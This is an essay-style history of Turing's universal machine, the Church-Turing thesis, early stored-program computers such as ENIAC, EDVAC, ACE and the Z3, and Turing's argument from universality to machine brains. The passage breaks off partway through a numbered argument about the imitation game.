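# Universal computers and the origins of predictions of machine intelligence

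## What it means for a computer to be universal

A universal computer is a machine that can imitate any machine in a given class from a description of it. The English mathematician Alan Turing developed the idea in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, to settle a question in logic. In 1950 and 1951 he used it to argue that if brains are machines of the right kind, a digital computer with a suitable program can behave like a brain. Versions of that argument later appeared in forecasts of machine intelligence based on computing power, in theories of machines that design better machines, and in early transhumanism, a movement that sought to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

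The mathematics underneath is exact, and it covers a good deal less than people have built on it.

### Turing machines

In the 1930s a computer was usually a person. Many thousands of clerks calculated by rote in commerce, government and research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started with such a clerk, working with pencil and squared paper, and reduced the work to steps simple enough for a machine.

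The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which stand in for what the clerk has to remember about how far the work has got. A table of rules determines each step entirely from the current state and the scanned symbol. For each pairing of the two, the table lists what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

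Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It has four states and starts in q1 on a blank tape. (The last column gives Turing's code for each rule, which comes in below.)

| State | Scanned square | Print | Move | Next state | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 | DADDCRDAA |
| q2 | blank | nothing | right | q3 | DAADDRDAAA |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 | DAAADDCCRDAAAA |
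| q4 | blank | nothing | right | q1 | DAAAADDRDA |

The two rules that print nothing are there because Turing kept alternate squares free for rough notes. This machine makes none.

A table of about the same size can add. Liesbeth De Mol gives one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. It represents a number n by n + 1 strokes, so 3 + 4 starts as four strokes, a gap and five strokes. The machine erases the first stroke, moves right to the gap, fills it with a stroke, then moves back and erases one more stroke from the front. This leaves eight strokes, which represent 7.

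### One machine that imitates the others

Each of those machines does one job. Turing then wrote out the table of a single machine, U, that can do the job of any of them. To make U imitate another machine, one writes that machine's table on U's tape.

For a universal machine to read another machine's table, the table has to be written as a string of symbols. Turing wrote state number i as D followed by i copies of A. A plain D stands for a blank, DC for 0 and DCC for 1, and R means a move to the right. The rule DADDCRDAA therefore breaks up into DA, D, DC, R and DAA, which means "in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right and enter state 2." This rule is one of four in the example machine, and with a semicolon after each, the whole machine is one line of text. Replacing the letters and semicolons with digits turns that line into a whole number, in this case 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

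U's tape begins with this description. After it U keeps a running record of the other machine, a series of snapshots in the same code. Each snapshot gives the contents of the other machine's tape, with the current state written just to the left of the scanned square. U then goes round a loop:

1. It finds the latest snapshot and marks the state and scanned symbol there. At the start these are DA and D, state 1 on a blank.
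2. It compares those letters with the opening letters of one rule after another until it finds a match. DAD matches the first rule.
3. It marks the remainder of the matching rule, which gives the symbol to print, the move and the next state.
4. It copies out a new snapshot with those changes made, prints any new 0 or 1 separately as output, and goes back to step 1.

After one pass the new snapshot is DCDAAD, which stands for a 0 followed by state 2 on a blank. On the next pass DAAD matches the second rule, and the snapshot becomes DCDDAAAD. (Turing's rules left off the final D whenever the imitated machine reached a fresh square. The logician Emil Post corrected this in 1947, as De Mol notes.) U does this by finding, marking, comparing, copying and erasing letters, and Turing built a table for each of those operations from simpler ones. To imitate a different machine, U needs only a different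 description, and its own table stays the same.

Turing wanted U for a proof about what machines cannot do. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method of deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Turing showed that there is none by first showing that no machine can test whether any given machine goes on printing digits for ever. Suppose such a tester existed. It could be combined with U to make a machine H, which goes through the whole numbers in order, picks out those that describe machines that print for ever, and writes down the first digit printed by the first such machine, the second digit printed by the second, and so on. Every stage finishes, so H itself prints for ever and must eventually reach its own number. To find the digit it needs at that stage, H must simulate itself up to that same digit, so it gets stuck.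 This contradiction shows that the tester cannot exist. U can do whatever any other Turing machine can do, but it has the same limits.

### The clicking wheel

Fourteen years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained universality to readers of a philosophy journal with a much smaller machine. A wheel clicks round through a third of a turn every second. A lever can hold it still, and a lamp lights in one of its three positions. Call the positions q1, q2 and q3, and write i0 when the lever leaves the wheel free and i1 when it holds the wheel. The next position depends only on the present one and the lever:

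| Lever | From q1 | From q2 | From q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i0 | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| i1 | q1 | q2 | q3 |

The lamp lights in q3 and is dark in the other two positions.

Turing called a machine that jumps from one definite state to another a discrete state machine. He conceded that, strictly, no such machines exist, since everything really moves continuously. But for most purposes one can ignore, for example, the positions a light switch passes through between on and off. Treating a machine as discrete makes its behaviour easier to predict. In the universe at large, a tiny error about the present can grow without limit. Turing's example was that displacing an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not build up in a discrete state machine, such as a wheel that still clicks round to its next position when it starts slightly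 out of place.

So anyone with the table can work out what the wheel will do, and a computer can do the working out. Here is a short program for it in the language Python:

```
next_state = {("q1", "i0"): "q2", ("q2", "i0"): "q3", ("q3", "i0"): "q1",
              ("q1", "i1"): "q1", ("q2", "i1"): "q2", ("q3", "i1"): "q3"}
lamp = {"q1": "dark", "q2": "dark", "q3": "lit"}

state = "q1"
for lever in ["i0", "i0", "i1", "i0"]:
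    state = next_state[(state, lever)]
    print(state, lamp[state])
```

If the lever is free for two seconds, held for one and then free again, the program prints q2 dark, q3 lit, q3 lit, q1 dark. The real wheel would go through the same positions. Nothing in the loop at the bottom is specific to wheels. Replacing the two tables, the starting state and the list of inputs makes the same loop imitate a turnstile or a set of traffic lights. The loop corresponds to U, and the tables correspond to the description on U's tape.

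Turing required that the computer have enough storage to hold the table and work fast enough to keep up, and that someone program it afresh for each machine it is to mimic.

### What a person can calculate by following rules

It is a theorem that U can do the work of any Turing machine. We can't prove in the same way that Turing machines can do everything we would call calculation, because "calculation" in the ordinary sense has no exact definition for a proof to start from.

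The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for what logicians call an effective method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, it must produce the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error, a person must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil, and it must require no insight or ingenuity. Checking a formula of propositional logic by truth table is effective in this sense, even though the table for a formula with fifty variables has about a quadrillion rows.

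The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person can always work through a Turing machine's table by hand. The thesis is named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent claim and published it a few months before Turing did. Both men were writing about human calculation.

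Turing's main argument for the thesis was an analysis of the clerk. A clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be almost identical. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance; nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Only finitely many of his states of mind matter to the work, and each elementary step changes at most one symbol. Given these limits, one can write a table for a machine that does what he does. Turing also had a reply for readers uneasy about equating states of mind with states of a machine. The clerk could leave himself a note at each step, with instructions for that step and for writing the next note, and these notes would replace the states of mind.

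The other well-known evidence is that people who started from very different ideas arrived at the same class of functions. Church had two definitions, one based on repeated substitution in formulas (the lambda calculus) and one based on equations that compute a function's values from other values (recursive functions). He and his student Stephen Kleene proved that both define the same functions of positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly these functions. Post's systems, Markov algorithms and register machines have since turned out to compute the same class. If each inventor had only formalised his own habits of calculating, one would expect some of the classes to differ.

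The logician Georg Kreisel was not satisfied: "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Equivalent definitions stand or fall together, so they could all have missed the same thing. There was a precedent of sorts. Logicians in the 1920s had a smaller class, the primitive recursive functions, and any hope that it took in everything calculable ended in 1928, when Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rule and that lies outside it. Still, that class fell within a few years, and nobody has produced such a counterexample to the class of 1936 in ninety. The agreement makes it very unlikely that the class is an accident of one notation. For the claim that it is the right class, Turing's clerk carries more of the weight. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the day, had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have come round only after he saw Turing's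 analysis. (Even he later doubted that the number of relevant states of mind has to stay finite.)

All of this evidence concerns what a person can do by rote. In the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, Jack Copeland complained that writers often treat this evidence as if it were about what any machine can calculate. Stronger claims, about all machines or all physical systems, often go by the same name as the thesis but need separate support.

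### Memory that can grow

The machine Turing described in 1936 has an endless tape, while real computers have a fixed amount of storage. A computer with fixed storage has a finite number of states, like a wheel that clicks between three positions, but it has far more of them. In 1950 Turing estimated that the computer running at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states. He measured storage capacity by the base-two logarithm of the number of states, which is about 165,000 for the Manchester machine and 1.6 for the wheel.

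A machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory is not universal, however many states it has. For example, it cannot check whether a row of opening brackets of any length is followed by an equal number of closing brackets. If the machine has N states, at least two of the rows with 0 to N opening brackets must leave it in the same state. When the same closing brackets follow those two rows, the machine gives the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them if the closing brackets match the other. A Turing machine can do the task because it can mark off the brackets on its tape.

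Turing got around this by imagining "more and more being added as required." A Turing machine never needs an infinite tape at any one moment, since after a thousand steps it has visited at most 1,001 squares. It only needs more tape to be available whenever it runs out. A real computer is universal on the same condition, that whenever a calculation fills its store, someone adds more and the machine can access it. Nobody can keep adding memory indefinitely. De Mol points out that some functions a Turing machine can compute would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

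### Three kinds of interchangeability

Turing concluded in 1950 that all digital computers are "in a sense equivalent." People have since interpreted that phrase in at least three ways, and only the first one below follows from the mathematics.

Given unlimited storage and time, any general-purpose computer can compute whatever any other can, because each is universal and so can take a description of the other and imitate it. This does not apply to a pocket calculator that cannot run arbitrary programs.

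Universality does not guarantee that computers are interchangeable in practice, because one may need too much time, memory or energy to do another's work. U has to search through a whole table and recopy a whole snapshot to imitate a single step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the modern example of a job that a supercomputer can finish in minutes but that would take a laptop decades.

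Interchangeability of minds, which many writers call substrate independence, means that the same program produces the same mind on any hardware. To derive this from Turing's theorem, one must also assume that a mind is the working of some program and that running the program is enough to produce the mind. Neither assumption follows from the theorem, which concerns the strings of symbols a machine can print.

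## Whether the stored-program computer came from Turing's universal machine

U keeps the description of the machine it imitates on the same tape as its working. Nearly every computer since the 1950s similarly holds its instructions in coded form in the same memory as its data. Many writers have concluded that the modern computer is Turing's universal machine built in hardware. Historians disagree, sometimes angrily, about whether the engineers of the 1940s thought of it that way.

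### Rewiring ENIAC

ENIAC was an electronic calculator that Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed at the University of Pennsylvania to compute artillery firing tables. It first ran in 1945. It had no list of instructions to read, so operators had to re-route cables and set switches by hand to give it a new task. This could take up to three weeks, according to Copeland and Sommaruga's *The Stored-Program Universal Computer* (2015).

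Much of ENIAC's hardware did only one job. One unit, with ten electronic steppers and its own counters, only controlled repetition. To make the machine choose between two courses according to a result, operators fitted special adaptors that fed digits of the result into the control lines. ENIAC also had very little memory for its size. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) report in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that 11,000 of its nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes went into a writable store of 200 decimal digits. Eckert estimated that the cables and switches in effect held about 7,000 more.

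Eckert had in mind a cheaper kind of memory, the mercury delay line. It sends digits as pulses through a tube of mercury and feeds them back in at the start, so they circulate for as long as the machine needs them. With a large memory of this kind, designers no longer had any reason to store instructions separately in cables. A shared memory also meant they did not have to guess how much room to give to instructions and how much to data, since the proportion varies from problem to problem.

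### The EDVAC report

The mathematician John von Neumann joined the group in 1944, and in spring 1945 he described a plan for ENIAC's successor in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. The report circulated under his name alone, which infuriated Eckert and Mauchly, and people still argue about who contributed what.

In this plan instructions are stored as numbers in the same memory as data. The machine fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next, unless the instruction is a jump to another part of the program. It performs one operation at a time in a single arithmetic unit. Von Neumann introduced the shared memory tentatively, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ." Computers built on this plan were far smaller than ENIAC. EDSAC, which began work at Cambridge in 1949, had about 3,000 tubes.

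EDVAC programs would have needed to alter their own instructions constantly. Suppose a program must add the numbers in memory locations 501 to 600. Instead of writing a hundred instructions, the programmer writes one, "add the number in 501", and has the machine increase the address by one after each use. The planned EDVAC had no other way of working through a list. It also had no conditional jump, so to choose between two courses, a program would use an operation that picked one of two numbers according to an earlier result, then copy that number into the address part of a jump instruction.

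Von Neumann let a program change the address in an instruction but no other part of it. Each word of memory had 32 bits, one of which marked the word as an instruction or as data. A number sent to a data word replaced the whole word, but a number sent to an instruction word replaced only its 13-bit address. A program could therefore change "add the number in 501" to "add the number in 502", but not to "subtract the number in 501". Later designers, including von Neumann's own group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, dropped the restriction. They also added conditional jumps, which made much of the altering unnecessary.

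### What Turing's ACE added

Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory in London in 1945 and by the end of the year had designed a computer of his own, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. He had studied von Neumann's report and told his readers to read the two together. He took over its notation for circuits and its design for an adder. Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, list 21 important ideas in the ACE proposal and find only five of them in the EDVAC report. Turing also supplied detailed circuits, sample programs and a budget of £11,200. (Carpenter and Doran credit him with starting the computer industry's tradition of hopeless underestimates.)

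Turing treated instructions as numbers like any others, with no tag to protect them, and his method of branching did arithmetic on them. He wrote that this gave the machine "the possibility of constructing its own orders." He also planned programs that would work on other programs, for example by combining several pieces of code into one.

Turing expected programmers to build large programs out of a library of small ones, called subroutines. When a subroutine finishes, the machine has to go back to where it was before. Because one subroutine may call another, the machine may have to keep track of several such places at once. Turing handled this with two routines called BURY and UNBURY. BURY puts the place to return to on top of a pile, and UNBURY takes the top one off, so the machine returns from the most recent call first. Programmers now call such a pile a stack.

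The ACE's instructions were unlike EDVAC's. Most early computers had codes for "add", "subtract" and so on. An ACE instruction only moved a number from one place to another, but some places did arithmetic on what arrived. One destination, for example, added the two numbers sent to it. Turing wanted speed above all, so he scattered instructions through the delay lines, timing each one to emerge just as the machine needed it.

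Turing also had a wider range of uses in mind for the ACE than von Neumann had set out for EDVAC, which was to be a very fast calculator. Turing's examples included solving jigsaws and playing chess.

The laboratory built only a reduced version, the Pilot ACE, which first ran in May 1950 and was for some time the fastest computer in the world. The report had little chance to influence anyone outside a small circle, because copies had run out by 1948 and it did not reappear until 1972. Carpenter and Doran find that all of its ideas appeared in other people's computers within about fifteen years, but they can't tell how many spread by word of mouth and how many other people came up with independently.

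### What "stored program" means

Neither design used the phrase "stored program". Haigh and colleagues searched publications of the 1940s and did not find it. The earliest use they found is in a 1949 proposal by Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, whose team had a machine that could take its program from a plugboard or from electronic memory and needed a name for the second arrangement. The phrase stayed fairly obscure until the 1970s, when people began arguing about which computer had been first. It was useful in that argument, and two British machines shared the title of "first stored-program computer". The Manchester "Baby", a small test machine, ran its first program on 21 June 1948, and EDSAC was the first of practical use.

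The historian Doron Swade once asked his colleagues and some computer pioneers why the stored program mattered. They all agreed that it was the defining feature of the modern computer, but they all gave different reasons. Haigh and colleagues think Swade had found a real problem, because historians were using one phrase for several innovations in the EDVAC report. They propose three narrower terms instead, using "paradigm" to mean a model that other people copy and develop.

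| Term | What it covers | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Modern code paradigm | A program runs automatically as a sequence of simple coded instructions. It can jump to another point, and the addresses it works on can change as it runs. | Still describes the code that processors execute |
| Von Neumann architecture paradigm | Memory, control and arithmetic are separate units. The machine does one operation at a time and passes all memory transfers through the arithmetic unit. | Parallel processing and other changes gradually eroded it |
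| EDVAC hardware paradigm | The machine has a large delay-line or storage-tube memory, all-electronic logic and binary numbers, with as little special-purpose equipment as possible. | Faded first, as transistors and magnetic memory came in |

Some early machines had one of these without the others. In early 1948 a team working with von Neumann converted ENIAC so that it read coded instructions from banks of switches. ENIAC then ran a long program with conditional branches and a subroutine, some weeks or months before the Baby ran its first program. It could not write to those switches, and it still had all its tubes. It plainly followed the modern code paradigm but not the EDVAC hardware paradigm, so whether it was now a stored-program computer depends on how the term is defined.

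Copeland and Sommaruga reject the proposal, arguing that the pioneers had the concept under other names, such as storing "orders" or "instruction tables", and that the new terms are meant to put von Neumann at the centre. The first point seems right. But they divide the stored program into layers themselves. Instructions may sit in memory that the machine can only read, or in memory that it could also alter. A machine that does alter its instructions may only add and remove markers, or it may change the operation an instruction specifies. On their analysis, U marks its instructions and then restores them, and the two designs of 1945 are the first in which a machine changes what its instructions specify. So even the strongest defenders of Turing's claim find only part of the later concept in his 1936 paper.

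### What Turing's paper contributed

Copeland and the logician Martin Davis trace the modern computer to Turing's 1936 paper. Copeland and Sommaruga argue that it introduced both ideas on which computing rests: a universal machine, and a program held in memory in the same form as data. The historians Thomas Haigh, Edgar Daylight and Leo Corry doubt that the universal machine led to the modern computer, though they don't deny that the two are similar.

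There is decent evidence connecting the ACE to the universal machine. Turing did not mention the universal machine in the proposal, but he did in a draft, part of which survives. He explained there that the long tape of his 1936 machine would not suit a practical computer, because the time needed to reach a symbol on a tape grows in proportion to the amount stored. But if memory locations are numbered, about twenty binary digits are enough to pick out one among a million. The laboratory's director wrote in 1946 that the project started from Turing's earlier paper, and in a 1947 lecture Turing called machines such as the ACE "practical versions of the universal machine."

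Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, points out that the draft deals only with access time and does not mention storing instructions as data. But Turing's 1947 lecture leaves little doubt that by then he saw the ACE as a practical version of his universal machine.

It is much less clear whether Turing already wanted to build a universal machine in 1936. Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had led him to the problem, said in an interview long afterwards that Turing was interested in making one "right from the start." He had said so more cautiously in a 1954 obituary. Corry disputes this by pointing to 1939, when Turing needed many calculations for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Turing started on an analog machine with pulley wheels, modelled on one that predicted tides at Liverpool, and could not think of any use for it outside that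 problem. His biographer Andrew Hodges found "not a shred of direct evidence" that he was thinking of constructing a universal machine when he wrote the paper. Newman may still be right that the possibility interested Turing, who could have been interested without planning to build one.

EDVAC is the harder case, because most later computers descend from it. Von Neumann certainly admired Turing's result, and Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* collects the testimony. The physicist Stanley Frankel recalled that in about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann urged him to study Turing's paper and "firmly emphasized" that the fundamental conception was Turing's. Julian Bigelow, von Neumann's chief engineer at Princeton, called the universal machine "the germinal idea" and remembered that von Neumann gave the paper to his engineers to read. Von Neumann himself wrote in 1946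 that Turing's "great positive contribution" was to show that "one, definite mechanism can ..."

Frankel was writing in 1972 and Bigelow was speaking in 1971, when the computer had long been a success and its origins were in dispute. Daylight (2014), in *A Turing Tale*, distrusts such recollections for that reason. He also argues that von Neumann's letter does not show what Copeland takes it to show. Von Neumann was praising universality, and a stored program is one way of making a practical universal machine. A machine can also be universal with its program outside its memory. Charles Babbage's unfinished nineteenth-century Analytical Engine, for example, would have read its instructions from punched cards.

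The documents of 1945 suggest that Turing's role was limited. The EDVAC report cites only one publication, a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealised neurons, from which von Neumann adapted his notation for circuits. That paper cites Turing, but this is only an indirect link. Better evidence of a link is in the typescript of some lectures on high-speed computing that von Neumann prepared in the second half of the year. In them he described Turing's machines, remarked that the analogy with real computers breaks down because "one cannot wait for the machine to go all eternity for his answer", and then explained the universal machine clearly and correctly. He evidently understood the idea, but he did not use it in his detailed writings on how to design a computer.

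His 1946 report on the Princeton computer, written with Arthur Burks and Herman Goldstine, comes closest. In one sentence, they wrote that formal logic shows there are codes adequate "in abstracto" for any sequence of operations, and Burks later confirmed that this refers to Turing. But in the next sentence they wrote that the "really decisive considerations" in choosing a code were practical, such as simple equipment and speed.

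Eckert and Mauchly's early discussions also count against the claim that EDVAC descends from Turing's 1936 paper. By their account and Burks's, they were already talking about putting instructions and data in the same memory before von Neumann first visited. Copeland and Sommaruga accept this and say only that Eckert had the idea about eight years after Turing. But Turing's having the idea first does not show that Eckert got it from him, and Eckert's reasons had to do with cables and the price of tubes. Turing's paper probably helped von Neumann see how much such a machine could do, but the case that it gave him the design is weak.

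### A universal machine that nobody would program

A computer needs surprisingly little to be universal. The German engineer Konrad Zuse finished his Z3 in 1941. It used telephone-style relays and read its instructions from punched film. It could add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots, but it had no conditional jump, so it could only carry out a fixed sequence of operations. Rojas (1997) proved in *How to Make Zuse's Z3 a Universal Computer* that it was nevertheless universal in principle, in the same sense as any computer with limited memory.

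His trick is to glue the ends of the tape together, making a loop, and to replace every choice with arithmetic. Suppose a program has many sections and only section 3 should have any effect on this pass. The Z3 has to execute all of them anyway. So Rojas gives each section a number t, which is 0 if it is the chosen section and 1 if it is not. Wherever the section would have put a new value in memory, it stores this instead:

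new contents = t × old contents + (1 − t) × new value

If memory holds 5 and the section calculates 7, then t = 0 gives 7 and t = 1 leaves the 5 alone.

The Z3 must also get t by arithmetic. Let z be the number of the chosen section and i the number of the current one. The machine squares z − i to get d, then divides d by d − 0.001. The result is 0 if the sections match and slightly more than 1 if they don't. The machine then adds 65,536 and subtracts it again, which removes the extra fraction because the Z3 keeps too few digits to hold both the large number and the fraction.

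A Turing machine also has to look up places in a table, but the Z3 could not use a calculated number as an address. Rojas's program therefore reads every location in the relevant part of memory and discards all but the one it needs. To let the simulated machine stop, the program divides 0 by the number of the current state on each pass. In state 0 the result is undefined, which makes the Z3 halt.

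All this works in theory, but Rojas concedes a "terrible slowdown" and says that nobody would program the Z3 this way. The tape would have to be so long that he thought the mechanical problems were probably insoluble. As it was actually used, Zuse's machine was not equivalent to a modern computer.

There are similar results for other machines. Benjamin Wells argued in 2003 that ten of the British codebreaking machines called Colossus, the number that existed in 1945, could together implement a universal Turing machine. But Jack Good, who worked with them, recalled that Colossus could not even be made to do long multiplication. A computer's practical uses depend on its speed, memory and setup time, which Eckert, von Neumann and Turing spent 1945 trying to improve.

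The Z3 also supports Daylight's distinction, because its program is never stored in its memory. In an earlier paper, *Conditional Branching is not Necessary for Universal Computation*, Rojas (1996) showed that a stored-program machine can also do without conditional jumps if its programs can modify themselves. He warned against using program storage alone to distinguish calculators from universal computers, because the machine's instruction set also matters.

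### How Turing became a founder

Few people in the 1940s described computers as universal Turing machines. As late as 1955 Howard Aiken, who had designed the Harvard Mark I, said it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered" if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for making out department-store bills.

Davis later called Aiken's remark preposterous because it came two decades after Turing's paper. Daylight thinks this is unfair to Aiken, who had advanced computing without the universal machine. When Aiken spoke, Davis himself was still working out how the theory applied to real computers. In his 1958 textbook, *Computability and Unsolvability*, he told readers they could skip the page on that subject as a digression. According to Daylight, the book gave new insight to many mathematically inclined programmers,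 a large share of whom had never heard of Turing.

The theory had also changed by then. Turing's 1936 machines took no input and printed the digits of a number without stopping, which is not how most people use computers. Over about three decades, Post, Church, Kleene, Davis and others revised them into the form textbooks now use, in which a machine starts with some input and may stop with a result.

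Programmers, unlike the builders of hardware, had a use for the idea of a universal machine. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries it out step by step, much as U does with a description on its tape. Daylight, in *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy*, gives the example of John McCarthy's group, whose LISP interpreter drew partly on the universal machine. He adds that anyone making a general claim about Turing's legacy should find several specific people for whom it holds.

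A small group interested in the theory of programming languages, including Saul Gorn, John Carr and Alan Perlis, did much to make Turing's name known. In the mid-1960s the Association for Computing Machinery named its main award after him. Perlis was the first to receive it, in 1966, as Vardi notes in *Would Turing Have Won the Turing Award* (2017).

Computer science was then new, and it was not obvious that it was a discipline rather than a branch of engineering or mathematics. In *Why did computer science make a hero out of Turing?*, Bullynck, Daylight and de Mol (2015) compare Turing's place in computer science with Carl Friedrich Gauss's in mathematics. They argue that a discipline needs heroes in the history used to justify and strengthen its identity. Turing suited computer science well because his paper gave it a theory that did not depend on any particular machine. Haigh and colleagues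 describe a matching change in how people explained the stored program. Its designers had valued it for saving equipment and set-up time. Later writers justified it by its connection with universality and by the ability of programs to alter themselves, a practice most programmers had by then learned to avoid.

The claim that Turing's 1936 paper had led to the stored-program computer came later still. His wartime work remained secret until the 1970s, and hardly anyone had seen the ACE report. Copeland and Sommaruga believe that the first historians to trace the stored program to the 1936 paper were Carpenter and Doran in 1977, more than ten years after the Turing Award was established.

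## Turing's argument from universality to machine brains

Turing himself had a bolder use for universality than justifying a new discipline. On 15 May 1951 he gave a talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, in which he defended the habit of calling computers brains. It was one of five talks on calculating machines broadcast that May and June. Jones, in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, names the other speakers as Douglas Hartree, Max Newman, Freddie Williams and Maurice Wilkes. Hartree had already put a different view. (Turing did not listen to the first broadcast of his own talk, but his mother remembered that he plucked up the courage for the repeat in July.)

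Turing told his listeners that a digital computer can replace any rival design of calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. The computer is programmed to work out what the rival would print and then print the same thing. So if a brain is a machine of the right kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

### The premises

Turing said that this argument "involves several assumptions which can quite reasonably be challenged", and he went through them. In order, the argument needs the following:

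1. A brain is a machine of the calculating kind, which takes in information and gives out results.
2. Calculation can in principle predict what a brain will do.
3. The computer has enough storage for the calculation.
4. The computer is fast enough.
5. Someone can find the right program.

Turing was much surer of some of these assumptions than of others. He thought that likening a brain to a calculator was only a way of saying that he was talking about brains and not feet or jaws. He conceded that nobody knew how to predict a brain's behaviour by calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that such prediction was impossible even in theory. He thought the computers of 1951 probably lacked the necessary storage but might well be fast enough. He considered the "wisest ground" for criticising talk of electronic brains to be that nobody knew how to write the program. He agreed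 entirely with that criticism, but was inclined to believe that someone would succeed.

Universality connects a claim about brains to a conclusion about ordinary computers, but it does not prove any of the five. If a person following rules could in principle calculate what a brain will do, then some program can do it too, and any general-purpose computer with enough storage and time can run that program, so nobody has to invent a special brain-like machine. Universality does not show how long the program is or how to find it. It also does not show whether brains are calculable, which depends on how brains work, or whether computers can be made big and fast enough, which is an engineering question.

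### Whether a brain is the right kind of machine

Turing had classified machines three years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory. He called a machine "active" if its purpose is to produce a definite physical effect and "controlling" if it deals only with information. The physical effects of a controlling machine can be as small as one likes, provided that disturbances do not obscure the signals. Jack Copeland reprinted the report, with the 1947 lecture and the radio talk, in *The Essential Turing* (2004).

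| Machine | Discrete or continuous | Active or controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer | Continuous | Active |
| Telephone | Continuous | Controlling |
| Brunsviga desk calculator | Discrete | Controlling |
| ENIAC and ACE | Discrete | Controlling |
| Brain | Probably continuous | Controlling |

Turing's main evidence for treating people as machines was that engineers could already imitate small parts of them. A microphone could imitate an ear, and a television camera an eye. Electronic circuits, like nerves, could pass information from place to place and store it. He considered replacing a whole man part by part and letting the result roam the countryside to learn for itself, but wrote that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious." He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body. The comparison with nerves does suggest that brains handle information, but imitating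 ears and eyes is weak evidence that a machine could imitate a brain, because ears and eyes are easier to imitate.

The word "probably" in the last row of the table is a bigger problem. In 1950 Turing defined universality as the ability to mimic any discrete state machine, such as his clicking wheel. But in the same paper he wrote that the nervous system "is certainly not a discrete-state machine," because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. So universality, taken strictly, does not cover brains.

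Turing replied that the computer need not predict exactly what the continuous machine will do, as long as it does the right sort of thing. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities and so gives slightly inaccurate answers. Asked for the value of π, it might print 3.13 or 3.15. A digital computer cannot tell which, but it can pick an answer at random, with these probabilities:

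| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

The same reply partly answers Eddington's objection, which was based on the indeterminacy principle in quantum mechanics. Turing did not answer him directly in the talk, but when discussing free will a few minutes later, he suggested making a computer's behaviour depend on "a roulette wheel or a supply of radium", or on a program whose results merely look random. He had already written a program of the second kind for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

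A computer with a roulette wheel would not make the same choices as a particular brain. It could make choices of the same kind, but only if someone could calculate how likely the brain is to do each thing. The premise about prediction is therefore weaker but still necessary. Newman said long afterwards that Turing was firmly convinced that the brain itself contains some such source of chance.

The argument also depends on what "calculating machine" means. Copeland suggests that Turing might have explained the term by listing examples, such as the Brunsviga and the differential analyser, or might have defined it as any machine that does what a clerk can do by rule with paper and pencil. Under the second definition, a computer can very plausibly replace every calculating machine, but it is not at all obvious that a brain is one. A brain can certainly do what a clerk does, but the argument requires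 that a clerk with enough paper could work out whatever a brain does. In the talk, Turing used a broader description, any machine that accepts data and later prints results. A brain fits this description much better, but the evidence from the clerk does not show that a computer can replace every such machine, and philosophers still argue about whether anything else in the theory of computation shows this.

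### One question about one computer

In the 1950 paper, Turing had used universality for a slightly different purpose, to clarify the question "Can machines think?" He first replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to decide which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, the other player is a man, and the interrogator has to pick out the machine.

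An earlier version of this test used chess. In 1948 Turing described a poor player who receives moves from another room and has to guess whether they come from a second poor player or from someone following a written set of rules. He had tried a similar experiment and reported that it could be quite difficult to tell. Gonçalves argues in *Can machines think?* that Turing changed to conversation partly because of a seminar at Manchester in October 1949, where Turing stressed that the universal machine can turn itself into any other machine. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was unimpressed and later wrote that a machine can play routine chess because the rules of the art can be specified.

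Turing allowed only digital computers to play the imitation game. He admitted that this looked like a drastic restriction, then used universality to show that it excludes very little:

1. Suppose that some discrete state machine would do well in the game.
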